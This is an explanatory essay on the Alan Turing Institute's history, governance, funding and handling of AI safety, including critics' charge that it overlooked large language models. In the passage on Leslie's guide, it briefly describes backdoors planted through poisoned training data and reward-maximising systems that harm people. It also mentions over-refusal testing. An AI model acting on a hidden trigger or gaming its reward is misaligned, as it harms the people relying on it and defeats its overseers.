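# The Alan Turing Institute and the British AI research establishment on AI safety

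## What the Alan Turing Institute is and who runs British AI research

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for artificial intelligence (AI) and data science. It is a charity headquartered in the British Library in London and named after Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science. The government promised money for it in 2014, and five universities launched it a year later. By March 2025 it had 433 employees and an annual income of about £49 million, roughly three quarters of it from the state.

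Britain already had a national body for AI, the Alan Turing Institute, when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the dangers of AI became a subject of public debate. Critics and defenders have disputed ever since how well the Institute and the senior academics around it responded. Much of the dispute stems from how the government and the universities set up the Institute.

### From a Budget promise to a national institute

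In the 2014 Budget George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced £42 million over five years for a data science institute in Turing's memory. "Big data" was the fashionable term then, and few people outside the field talked about AI. The job of setting up the institute went to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that pays for most British university research in engineering, computing and the physical sciences. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, had recommended such an institute, according to EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), an outside panel's report on the Institute's first years.

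EPSRC held a competition that more than 20 universities entered, and chose Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London (UCL) and Warwick. This account comes from a hostile essay by the writer Alex Chalmers, which Muffett (2025) reposted on his blog as *How not to build an AI Institute*. The government turned down a bid from Liverpool to house the headquarters and put them in London. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist involved from July 2014, was also critical of the initial setup. In *Ten Years of Turing*, the slides of a personal retrospective, Crowcroft (2025) called it "daft", and both exclusive and fragmented. He noted that Imperial College London declined to be a partner.

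The Institute became a company on 26 March 2015, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*, and a registered charity that July. It added AI to its remit in 2017 on a government recommendation, but OpenCharities' *The Alan Turing Institute*, which reproduces the charity register, still lists its charitable object as education and research in "the fields of data sciences". Eight more universities joined between November 2017 and April 2018, bringing the total to 13, according to the University of Southampton (2018), one of the last two to join. The network has since grown to more than 60.

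### A joint venture, with vetoes

The Institute is legally a company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders and pays no dividends. Its founding members were the five universities and EPSRC, bound by a joint venture agreement. Each appointed one trustee to the board. The agreement also required the founders' trustees to always outnumber the others, so the board could have at most five independent trustees, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2020–21* (2021).

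The five founding universities held five of the eleven seats on a full board, not quite the majority that Chalmers described, and needed EPSRC's trustee to make six. This mattered less because every trustee had a veto. The panel that EPSRC convened in 2023 found that the agreement also drew trustees into operational decisions, which made the Institute slow to decide or change anything. By then the founding universities had stopped giving core funding, which made their hold on the board hard to justify. They have since agreed to new rules, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024), which also records a new five-year core award of £100 million.

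### Borrowed staff

Most of the scientists the Institute counted as its own were employed elsewhere. Their main title was Turing Fellow, held by established academics who kept their university posts and, by Chalmers's account, often gave the Institute no more than a couple of days a week. LIDA, the data analytics institute at Leeds, announced 40 fellowships for Leeds academics in 2021, including 15 reappointments. Undated slides that the Alan Turing Institute prepared for a meeting at the University of Exeter list 145 Turing Fellows, 19 research fellows, 13 software engineers and data scientists, and a business team of 50. UKRI's *The Alan Turing Institute 21/22*, a public grant record, described a community of more than 500 researchers in a year when the Institute's entire payroll, including finance and communications, was 283 people.

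The arrangement let a new body call on professors it could never have hired, and industrial and foreign partners told the 2023 panel that they liked having a single point of contact for several universities. Critics say the arrangement never produced an institution. One former employee described the Institute to Chalmers as "a set of sole traders", and recalled that some colleagues contributed while others treated it as a fancy coffee room.

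Crowcroft, an insider, agrees with Chalmers about the weakness but not about its cause. Chalmers blames the universities for joining to get back more money than they put in. Crowcroft says the design forced competitors to cooperate, but the sums were too small to change how they behaved, so the incentives were mostly reputational. He says partners kept some of their best areas to themselves, such as Cambridge's health research. The two explanations are compatible, since a university could care a good deal about its share of the grants and still have no reason to build up a rival in London.

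The review panel singled out the Research Engineering Group, an in-house team of software engineers, as a resource that no university and few commercial firms could match. Chalmers makes an exception for the defence and security programme, which also has its own team. Both relied less on borrowed professors than the rest of the Institute did, which is some evidence for the critics.

### Where the money came from and where it went

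The Institute received Osborne's £42 million as a single EPSRC grant, with £22 million for running costs and £20 million for premises and equipment. EPSRC added £10 million for running costs in November 2019. This core funding pays for the executive, rent, IT, legal and personnel staff and some research support, and the Institute has to find most of its research money elsewhere. For a while the core grant came one year at a time, which the 2023 panel thought had prevented any long-term planning.

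In the year to March 2020, the last before the pandemic, the Institute's income was £36 million. Research councils gave £13 million, and the 13 universities gave £1 million each. Companies, foundations and other research partners gave £7.8 million, and the remaining £2.2 million came from trading and investments. The Institute spent £34.5 million, half of it on research grants, mostly to the same universities.

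Chalmers alleges that in 2019 the five founders put in £5 million and received £9.8 million in grants, while the newer partners put in £8 million and received less than £4 million. The accounts confirm the contributions, but the Alan Turing Institute published two sets of figures for the grants, one in its list of grant recipients and one in a note on dealings with its members.

| Founder, year to March 2020 | Paid in (£m) | Grants, list of recipients (£m) | Grants, note on members (£m) |
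|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.03 |
| Edinburgh | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| Oxford | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.86 |
| UCL | 1.00 | 1.70 | 0.93 |
| Warwick | 1.00 | 2.42 | 1.31 |
| All five | 5.00 | 8.04 | 4.92 |

Neither column gives £9.8 million, and neither note gives a reason for the gap between them. The note on members also lists £1.6 million of re-charged staff time, administration and workshops, which would bring the higher total to £9.6 million. Chalmers may have counted something similar, or he may have meant the previous accounting year. His figure for the newcomers looks too low for this year, because seven of the eight are named in the list of recipients, with £7.1 million between them.

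On the higher figures, the founders won about £1.60 for every pound they paid and the newcomers about 90p. That is a real advantage, though much smaller than the one Chalmers describes. On the lower figures, the founders did not quite get their money back.

"Profit" is also an odd word for a research grant, since the university has to do the research. The Institute booked the full cost of each grant in the year of the award, even for three-year projects, so one year's total can be misleadingly high or low. Some of the money it handed out came from the government, which gave it £9.4 million that year for a programme called AI for Science and Government. The universities paid in £13 million, and the Institute charged £12.6 million of spending to the fund that held their contributions, so most of their money seems to have gone back to them.

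The conflict of interest is harder to explain away, because the founders were competing for grants from a body on whose board each of them had a veto. Each partner university named a liaison director whose real job, according to Chalmers, was to win as much of the grant money as possible for that university.

In 2020 the founders' original agreements ran out, the pandemic hit university finances, and the Institute cut the contribution from £1 million a year to £300,000. Government money has filled the gap since. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* shows government grants rising from £19 million in the year to March 2021 to £24 million four years later, and government contracts rising from £2.9 million to £12.9 million. The 2021 contract figure matches, to the nearest £10,000, that year's total income of Turing Innovations, the subsidiary through which the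 Institute runs its defence and security programme. In the last two years in that record, the Institute spent £8 million and then £9 million more than it received.

### The establishment around it

A fairly small set of bodies has shaped British AI research, though none is in charge of it. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) brings together the research councils and funds most public research grants. EPSRC, the council within it that matters most for AI, paid the Institute's core grant, appointed one of its trustees and organised its 2023 review. Professors from the leading university departments, including those at the Institute's founding universities and at Imperial and Southampton, apply for the grants and sit on the panels that award them. The AI Council, a committee of outside experts, advised ministers until the government let it lapse; Chalmers describes its members as mainly the great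 and good of academia. The Royal Society, which received its first charters in the 1660s, is a "self-governing Fellowship of distinguished scientists", according to its *Trustees’ report and financial statements* (2019). Ministers and journalists tend to treat its positions on AI as the voice of British science.

The same people have held posts in several of these places. Adrian Smith, a statistician, ran the Institute until 2023 and was president of the Royal Society for the last part of that time. Wendy Hall, a Southampton computer scientist, served on the AI Council and later helped lead Responsible AI UK, a UKRI-funded research programme. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor, directed the Institute's research on the foundations of AI from 2022 to 2024. They do not all agree, and "establishment" here means only that they had the posts, the grants and the access to ministers.

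Companies, above all London-based Google DeepMind, are an important part of British AI research outside the Alan Turing Institute. So is the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ministers founded as a separate body in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute.

### Two things that "safety" can mean

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, so a frontier model from 2023 is ordinary now.

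Responsible AI is work on fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and public trust in systems that people already use. The Institute has worked with NHS Scotland on a model that predicts which patients are at risk of emergency hospital admission. Someone working on responsible AI would check whether the predictions are as accurate for patients in poor districts as for those in rich ones, and whether a doctor can find out why a patient got a high score.

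Frontier-AI safety is work on severe harms from the most capable models, including dangerous misuse and the loss of human control. A typical task is to test, before a company releases a new model, whether the model would give someone with no scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. The most extreme harm considered is extinction, the possibility that AI kills all humans, which many writers call existential risk or x-risk. Some frontier-AI safety researchers consider this a serious possibility, while others think it is remote and worry about misuse.

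The two fields overlap in places, such as disinformation, and a researcher can care about both, but they require different resources. Studying the hospital model requires patient records, some statistics and the cooperation of a health service, all of which a university can arrange. To study the newest language model, a researcher needs engineers who know how such models work and access to a model owned by one of a handful of companies. The harm in question may also not have happened yet, so there may be no record of it to examine. An institute can therefore do a great deal of the first kind of work, and honestly describe it as safety, while doing none of the second.

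## What safety meant at the Institute before ChatGPT

The Institute took on AI in 2017. By the end of 2022 it had run a research programme called Safe and Ethical AI, written the government's guidance on AI ethics and safety, set up a hub for technical standards and built tests for software that detects online abuse. Nearly all of this work was in responsible AI.

### Safe and ethical AI

Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, headed the Safe and Ethical AI programme. The programme's public record is thin and consists largely of biographies such as the University of Cambridge's *Adrian Weller*. Weller works on trustworthy machine learning, which covers questions such as which facts about a person an algorithm may fairly use and how far people should be able to see why it reached a result.

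At the first AI UK, a public showcase the Institute held in March 2021, Weller discussed the AI Council's plans with its chair, Tabitha Goldstaub. The Council's members had divided "safe and ethical AI" into four areas, according to AIhub's *AI UK* (2021), a news site's report of the event. One was technical safety, which meant that a system should be robust, private and transparent, and should leave its user able to make ethical decisions. Another was regulation, because big companies would neglect ethics unless made to attend to it. The other two were explaining ethical AI to people and whether developers should build only what is in the public interest. Speakers at the event insisted that nobody should create AI unless it is safe and ethical, although ethics was not one of the four main headings in the Council's roadmap.

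### The guide for civil servants

*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019) gave a much fuller account of what safety should mean to a public body. David Leslie was the ethics fellow in the Institute's Public Policy Programme, which began in May 2018 and helped governments use data and AI. The programme worked on the guide with the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service, and the guide became the government's official guidance for the public sector.

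By 2020, seventy public bodies had asked the programme for help, including 13 government departments and eight police forces, according to *Rethink government with AI* (Dorobantu, 2022), the slides of a 2020 talk by the programme's deputy director, Cosmina Dorobantu. More than 65 researchers from ten universities were working on its projects. Dorobantu told the audience that AI was neither new nor "all that it is hyped up to be". That was sensible advice for officials when companies were trying to sell them software, but it has proved a poor forecast.

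Leslie's guide opens with a table of six kinds of harm: discrimination, loss of autonomy and redress, results that nobody can explain, invasions of privacy, weaker social ties, and unreliable or unsafe results. Quite simple software can cause all of them. The guide's advice rests on the principles of fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. Leslie puts safety under sustainability, as "technical sustainability", next to the assessment of a project's effects on society.

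A safe system, on this account, must be accurate, reliable, secure and robust. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model gives the right output, though a team may need to count some errors as worse than others. With a rare disease, for instance, a model that always answered "healthy" would be right nearly every time while missing every case. A reliable system behaves exactly as its designers intended and keeps to its specification. A secure system keeps its information intact and confidential, and stays available to authorised users, even under attack. A robust system stays reliable and accurate in harsh conditions, which for Leslie include hostile interference, users' mistakes, and a learning system pursuing its goal in a skewed way.

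The guide describes several ways a system can fail these standards. The world can change until a model's training data no longer describe it, which engineers call concept drift. A brittle model can make serious errors in situations unlike those in its training. Attackers can alter a few pixels in an image so that a model mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. They can also plant bad examples in the training data so that the model works normally until it encounters a trigger they have chosen.

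The last danger on the list is the closest the guide comes to frontier-AI safety. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a score, called the reward, that its designers define. Leslie warns that such a system may maximise its reward in a way that harms people, because its designers did not foresee the situation and the system lacks the common sense or empathy to recognise it. Leslie's remedies are extensive simulation, constant monitoring, making the system easier to interpret, and building in ways for humans to override it and shut it down.

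This case exposes a weakness in the guide's definition of reliability. A system that maximises the reward its designers wrote down fully meets its specification, but may still do something they never intended. This gap between what designers specify and what they want was already a central subject for safety researchers, and Leslie knew of their work. The guide's reading list on safety includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and an article on specification by researchers at DeepMind. But Leslie gives the problem only a few paragraphs, and notes that it belongs to a different kind of machine learning from the one the guide mostly covers.

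Neither the table of harms nor the chapter on safety mentions losing control of a highly capable system. The chapter presents shut-down as a feature for engineers to install and doesn't suggest that a system might act to prevent it. Elsewhere Leslie calls AI systems "inert and program-based machinery" that cannot bear moral responsibility. The conclusion describes AI as a "gatekeeper technology" that could bring great gains or significant risks to society's future, depending on what humans choose to do with it.

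The guide mainly recommends that public bodies carry out a series of assessments and keep records. One of Leslie's examples is software that predicts for social workers which children are at risk of mistreatment. Before building it, the team would assess whom the project could affect and whether it is ethically permissible, and would open that assessment to the public if the effects looked significant. It would also start a factsheet on where the data came from, choose one of the guide's six definitions of fairness, and publish the choice. After training and testing the model, the team would revisit the impact assessment, publish it before launch, and set a date for another review with public consultation.

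The team would also keep a log of its own checks on accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. Social workers would need training so that they neither deferred to the software nor ignored it, and they would have to explain their decisions to families in plain language. A high score based on a family's welfare and mental health records should prompt them to consider what those records mean in that family's life.

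A council that did all this would probably catch many bad projects early. But the safety checks are self-assessments, which are a modest safeguard for a council and would be a weak one for a company rushing to release a frontier model.

Leaving such models out was easy to defend in 2019, because no council or ministry was about to deploy a highly capable general system and Leslie was writing for people who run ordinary public projects. But the guide had "safety" in its title and the government's backing, so an official who read it could reasonably have concluded that it covered the subject. Ministers liked the approach enough that the National AI Strategy of 2021 called for an updated, longer version. This became a series of eight workbooks, according to the series introduction, the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024). By the time that introduction came out,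 the government had set up AISI to deal with frontier models.

### The AI Standards Hub

The same strategy led to the AI Standards Hub. A technical standard is an agreed written specification, for example of how to test a product or record its risks. Companies often follow standards because customers or regulators expect it. According to the UK government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, ministers wanted Britain to have more say in global AI standards and chose the Institute to lead a pilot. Its partners were the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory, which looks after the country's measurement standards.

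The AI Standards Hub opened on 12 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT. AIhub's *Launch of the AI Standards Hub* (2022) lists a database of standards, collections of policy and research documents, training materials and forums, with plans for events and research. The hub was meant to help companies, regulators, academics and campaigners understand, use and take part in writing standards. This approach suited hospital software better than frontier models, because standards usually set down methods that people in a field have already worked out, and in 2022 nobody had a settled way to test a language model for dangerous abilities.

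### HateCheck

The Institute's online safety researchers were already testing AI products built by others, and one of their studies is closer in method to later work on frontier models than anything in Leslie's guide. Social media companies use software to detect hateful posts because there are far too many posts for people to read. Researchers usually judged such software by scoring it on a held-back part of a collection of labelled posts.

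In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) argued that such scores can mislead. If the whole collection has the same quirks, a model can score well by learning them. For instance, it may learn that the names of certain groups often appear in hateful posts, and then treat the names themselves as signs of hate. A single overall score also gives little idea of where a model goes wrong. Three of the six authors worked at the Institute, and two of them had support from the UKRI fund that also paid for the AI for Science and Government programme.

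The team borrowed a method from software engineering called functional testing. The tester ignores how a program works inside, feeds it inputs that each probe one behaviour, and checks the outputs. To decide which behaviours to probe, the team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Most of these people had been targets of it. The team came up with 59 candidate behaviours and kept 29. It left out any that depended on context beyond a single English text, and any, such as jokes, where people disagree about what counts as hateful.

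Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful statements, from open threats to insults with altered spelling. The other 11 contain harmless statements that resemble hateful ones. "I love immigrants" differs by one word from "I hate immigrants", so a detector that relies on the word "immigrants" alone will get one of them wrong. The team wrote most of the cases as templates and filled in the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

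Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, with five reviewing each of 3,901 cases. Their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team dropped 173 cases, some because the annotators disagreed about them and the rest because they came from the same templates as the disputed ones. That left 3,728 cases, of which 68.8% were hateful.

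The team ran the tests on four detectors. Two were versions of BERT, a Google language model, which the team trained on different collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. The others were commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from the company Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of cases that each detector classified correctly.

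| Cases | Number | BERT, smaller collection | BERT, larger collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,728 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |
| All hateful | 2,563 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All non-hateful | 1,165 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Direct threats | 133 | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they insult | 81 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
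| Hateful statements negated | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

A program that called every case hateful would have scored higher overall than both versions of BERT. Perspective did best, but it flagged 96% of statements such as "No Muslim deserves to die" and 84% of statements that quoted hate to condemn it. SiftNinja missed 91% of the hateful cases, even though the researchers counted its mildest warning as a detection.

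A company that relied on Perspective alone to moderate a real platform would have removed many replies from people objecting to abuse, and many posts in which members of a targeted group used a word they had reclaimed. Perspective scored about 80% for every group in the template cases, but the two BERT models were less accurate for some groups than for others. The one trained on the smaller collection of tweets correctly classified 35% of the cases that mentioned women and 69% to 74% of those that mentioned any other group. The one trained on the larger collection did worst on disabled people, at 37%. The two models have the same architecture, so much of the difference between them must come from the tweets the team trained them on.

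Passing a HateCheck test shows that a model lacks one particular weakness, and Röttger and colleagues described claiming much more than that as misuse. The same caution applies to evaluations of frontier models, which resemble HateCheck in other ways. Outsiders often run them without seeing inside the model, take their list of dangers partly from people with practical experience, and include harmless requests to check whether the model refuses everything.

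HateCheck differs from tests of frontier models more than it resembles them. It measures how well a product does the job its makers sell it for. Someone who tests whether a frontier model could help a novice make a biological weapon hopes that it will do badly, but has to try hard to get the best out of it, because a half-hearted test would make a dangerous model look safe. Ten trained annotators on £16 an hour could settle whether a sentence was hateful, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a long answer about a pathogen would be useful. A frontier model can also write computer code and carry out tasks, whereas a hate-speech detector only labels text.

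Röttger and colleagues extended HateCheck to ten languages in *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which has 36,582 test cases. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied them to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not built to detect hate speech.

General-purpose models can now do much of what specialised classifiers used to do, and their evaluators have to test a far wider range of behaviour, from giving dangerous advice to acting without permission. In 2023 Röttger and Vidgen applied the method of matched cases to chatbots with XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. The Institute later closed its online safety projects. Still, HateCheck is evidence against the criticism that the Institute ignored language models, because it tested classifiers built on BERT, a small language model by later standards.

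### Contacts with safety researchers

Two of the Institute's founding universities had their own centres where people worked on the extreme dangers of AI. Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, whose interests were broader. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. DeepMind was one of the few companies with an AI safety team.

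The clearest link to any of them is Weller, who held posts at the Institute and the Leverhulme Centre at the same time, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Adrian Weller*. At the Leverhulme Centre, Weller directed a programme on trust and society that covered fairness, accountability and democracy, with projects on when people can trust an AI system and on medical software that nobody can fully explain. The Institute's own programme covered much the same subjects, so work on extinction risk would not naturally have reached the Institute through Weller.

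Weller knew people who worried about extinction. *Adrian Weller*, a profile published by the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with existential risk, records that he went to the charity's AI safety workshops in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar in California, and organised related ones. Leslie's reading list includes the principles from the 2017 Asilomar meeting. The subject was also familiar to lay audiences. When Weller gave the lecture *Trust Transparency and AI* (2018) at St George's House in Windsor, the host began by mentioning people who foresee "the end of human civilisation as we know it".

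There is less sign of formal ties between the organisations. The partnerships chapter of the Alan Turing Institute's 2020–21 report lists the consultancy Accenture, the Francis Crick Institute, the Met Office, Singapore's defence research agency and about ten others, but not DeepMind or any of the three university centres. One year's list is weak evidence, since it would not include a joint seminar or a shared student.

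Closer ties would have mattered less if ordinary work on trustworthy AI carries over to frontier models, as Weller seems to have thought. When the Future of Life Institute asked for research related to existential safety, Weller mentioned the workshops and many papers on trustworthy machine learning. Some of this work does carry over. Leslie's guide covers hostile inputs, poisoned data, misdirected rewards, interpretability and human override, all of which are still studied in frontier-AI safety. The guide's procedures transfer less well, because they depend on a team knowing in advance what its system is for and whom it will affect, and the developer of a chatbot that people use for anything from recipes to computer code cannot know either.

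## The charge that the Institute missed large language models

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Nobody expected the Alan Turing Institute to have built it, but within six months critics were arguing that hardly anyone there had been paying attention to large language models. If they are right, Britain's official experts on AI overlooked the technology that now dominates the field, and they may have overlooked its dangers too.

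### The critics and what they wanted

Martin Goodson, who runs a company called Evolution AI, made the charge in May 2023 in an article for the data science and AI section of the Royal Statistical Society, the statisticians' professional body. The article was headlined "The Alan Turing Institute has failed to develop modern AI in the UK" and called the Institute "at best irrelevant" to modern AI in Britain. According to the Society's *June Newsletter*, it also drew attention to the government's lack of support for open-source AI, meaning models and code that their makers publish for anyone to use and alter. The section has had some connection to the Institute, since an undated committee list from the Society names Goodson as the section's chair and one of the Institute's researchers as a member.

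A month later Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, called for a new national laboratory to replace the Institute. They described it as a "Cern for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and hoped it would make Britain less dependent on Google DeepMind, according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* (2023). In their report, from the Tony Blair Institute, they criticised the whole system of official advice. Their main complaint was that government advisers had not noticed transformers or the language models built on them until ChatGPT was in the headlines.

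The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, lets a model weigh each word in a passage against the others. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all depend on it. Blair and Hague also complained in their report that the latest AI strategies of the Institute, the University of Cambridge and the government had little or nothing on language models or on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.

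The longest version of the charge is Alex Chalmers's essay, which Muffett reposted. It had appeared by 27 March 2025, when readers began arguing about it in alexicon's *What went wrong with the Alan Turing Institute?* (2025), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Chalmers interviewed current and former staff, research funders, academics and civil servants, nearly all unnamed, and concluded that the Institute's leaders had not been paying attention.

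Goodson wanted support for open-source developers, Blair and Hague wanted a laboratory that could do leading research, and Chalmers thought the government should never have let universities run the Institute. None of these critics was mainly complaining about safety. Chalmers does attack senior academics for scorning AI safety research, but as one more sign that they were out of touch.

### What the Institute had written

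Chalmers correctly counted one reference to large language models in the 66 pages of *Turing 2.0*, the five-year strategy that the Alan Turing Institute launched in March 2023. The phrase occurs on page 9, in a sentence about how GPT-3 and ChatGPT, both made by the American company OpenAI, could do anything from writing poetry to producing code. The sentence's footnote cites the management consultancy McKinsey. ChatGPT comes up again on the next page, as a sign that AI may complement people's jobs instead of replacing them.

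The search term is a little narrow, though. Policy writers in 2023 often preferred "foundation models", which means large models that a developer trains on a broad mass of data and others then adapt to many tasks. Language models are the best-known kind. The strategy uses "foundation models" twice, once in a list of underlying technologies and once among the Institute's targets, as an example of the nationally significant research it intended to focus on. This was a commitment of a sort, but only as an example. By contrast, the Institute planned a separate research cluster for digital twins, which are computer replicas of real objects or systems.

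The Institute's choice of work matters more than the word count. It picked three "grand challenges": health, the environment, and defence and national security. For each, it had asked whether the problem was serious, whether data science and AI could transform the field, and whether Britain had a special advantage there. A general-purpose technology is bound to do badly on such a test because it does not belong to any one field.

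The Institute acknowledged that it might have chosen wrongly. It admitted that the future is hard to predict and promised to keep watching for new technologies, but the only one it named was quantum computing, although ChatGPT had been released four months earlier. The Blair Institute's phrase "little to no mention" was fair.

Chalmers adds that the Institute's AI UK showcase had only one talk on generative AI in 2023, and that the speaker was Gary Marcus, an American critic of language models who had argued a year earlier that deep learning was hitting a wall. The Institute had promised more than 100 sessions. It was reasonable to invite a sceptic, but having no other speaker on the subject was a poor way to inform an audience of officials and business people.

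Chalmers's broadest claim is that the Institute's output did not mention language models until early 2023. That is false as stated, because HateCheck, the Institute's 2020 test of hate-speech detectors, covered two built on the language model BERT. Chalmers presumably meant large models that generate text, such as GPT-3, and the claim is more plausible for those. The case studies in *Turing 2.0* include sea-ice forecasts, London's air quality and guidelines for clinical trials, but none is about language models. HateCheck is also missing, so whoever chose the examples apparently did not consider it worth showcasing.

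### The AI Council, before and after

The AI Council did no better at first. Its *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, does not mention language models, transformers or GPT-3, which OpenAI had released about seven months earlier. Chalmers is right about that, but wrong to describe the Council as mainly academics. Of the 20 members listed in the *Roadmap*, seven had their main post at a university or college, and another seven came from companies, including Microsoft, Mastercard and the online grocer Ocado. Adrian Smith, then head of the Institute, was also a member. More than 100 other experts contributed, including Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind. Whatever these contributors told the Council, academics were not solely responsible for the omission.

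An academic quoted anonymously by Chalmers thought that some members of the Council did not really believe in AI. The roadmap is evidence against this. It described the history of AI as a cycle of hype followed by "AI winters", when interest collapses, but said that this time was different. It attributed the recent advances to training data, networks and computing power that had grown by factors of a million or more, with algorithms that had mostly existed for a long time.

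That is a good short account of what produced GPT-3, but the Council's recommendations went against the trend it had described. It hoped that Britain, through the Institute, would leapfrog existing machine learning with methods that learn from small data sets, technology that connects computers to the nervous system, and AI that can explain its decisions. This was an understandable bet for a country that could not outspend the American companies, but so far it has failed.

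The Council changed its mind quickly after ChatGPT. In December 2022 it sent ministers a memo urging rapid action on language models, and the following April it made its case at length in a briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, led the work with Wendy Hall of Southampton, Nick Jennings of Loughborough, the Council's chair Tabitha Goldstaub, and Marc Warner, who ran the AI company Faculty. They now wrote that some abilities seemed to emerge only in very large models trained on very large amounts of data, and warned that the longer Britain waited, the harder it would be to close the gap.

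Their most interesting proposal, made in an annex, was for an AI "proving ground" modelled on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which the United States set up in 1915 because it feared losing its lead in aviation to the European powers. By the Second World War NACA had an airfield at Langley in Virginia, where engineers and test pilots tried out each new aircraft before it entered service. NACA tested aircraft that others had built, and when pilots ran into trouble, its researchers recreated the problem and worked with the manufacturers to solve it. It also had some of the best equipment in the world, including the most powerful wind tunnel of 1931.

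In the British version, companies would have built the AI models, and a well-funded public laboratory would have tested them and helped to fix what was wrong. The Council wanted scientists and engineers with international reputations to run the laboratory, and thought its facilities would attract good young researchers.

The memo came after ChatGPT, so it is no defence against the charge that the Council missed language models before then. It does count against Chalmers's picture of an academic old guard that learned nothing. Chalmers names Hall and Lawrence among the senior academics who resented the government's new direction, yet both worked on the memo.

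### Wooldridge and the surprise defence

When critics attacked the Institute in 2023, its senior researchers replied that singling it out was unfair because language models had taken the world by surprise. Chalmers quotes Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford professor then in charge of the Institute's foundational research, as saying that "hindsight is a wonderful thing."

Chalmers answers that language models were never a secret. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. British national newspapers covered the decision. Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth's annual *State of AI Report*, widely read in the industry, also discussed language models that year.

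The existence of the technology should not have surprised anyone who followed the news. But people, including many specialists, were surprised by how much the models improved as they grew, and by how eagerly the public took to them once there was a simple chat window. GPT-2 often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, and a sensible reader in 2019 could have dismissed it as a curiosity. That was harder in 2020, when GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples, without being retrained for each task.

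The surprise defence is fairly good when the Institute is compared with its peers, because Cambridge, the AI Council and the government had the same gap. It is much weaker given how the Institute described its own job, which implied that it ought to notice developments before its peers did. *Turing 2.0* offered government "truly independent, impartial and trusted advice" and claimed a position of national leadership that nobody else could fill.

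Wooldridge's other remarks suggest that the Institute's research leaders were unimpressed by language models as well as surprised by them. According to Chalmers, Wooldridge described the models in 2023 as "prompt completion", the sort of thing a mobile phone does. In the same article, Wooldridge treated AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, as a product of scale.

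The description of language models is accurate but incomplete. A model starts with a passage of text, works out a probability for each word or fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. A phone keyboard does something similar with a far smaller model. But predicting the next word well across much of what people have written requires a great deal of knowledge. A model that can reliably predict the last line of a worked sum has in effect learned to do the sum. With enough data and computing power, the same procedure can therefore complete computer programs.

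Scale is also a weak objection, since the AI Council had already named it as the main cause of AI's progress. The real disagreement is about whether scaling up counts as science. Researchers who think it doesn't can leave it to the companies and work on more elegant problems, but those who think new abilities appear as models grow have to accept that a handful of firms now own the most interesting objects in the field. Language models have since far exceeded what the phone comparison suggested. The sceptical view was legitimate for a professor to hold, but damaging when held by the head of foundational research at a national institute.

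These fragments call for some caution because a hostile writer selected them, and at least one of the criticisms based on them is mistaken. Chalmers reports that in January 2025 Wooldridge admitted he had not heard of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model was then causing a sensation, and calls this inexcusable in the most senior AI researcher at a national institute. But Wooldridge had left the Institute the previous summer. The copy on Muffett's blog includes a correction dated 2 April, but the criticism remains next to it.

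### Why it happened

Chalmers blames the universities more than anyone. Because most of the Institute's scientists were part-time fellows with university jobs, its research tended to follow what their departments were already doing. This does not explain why British departments were not working on language models.

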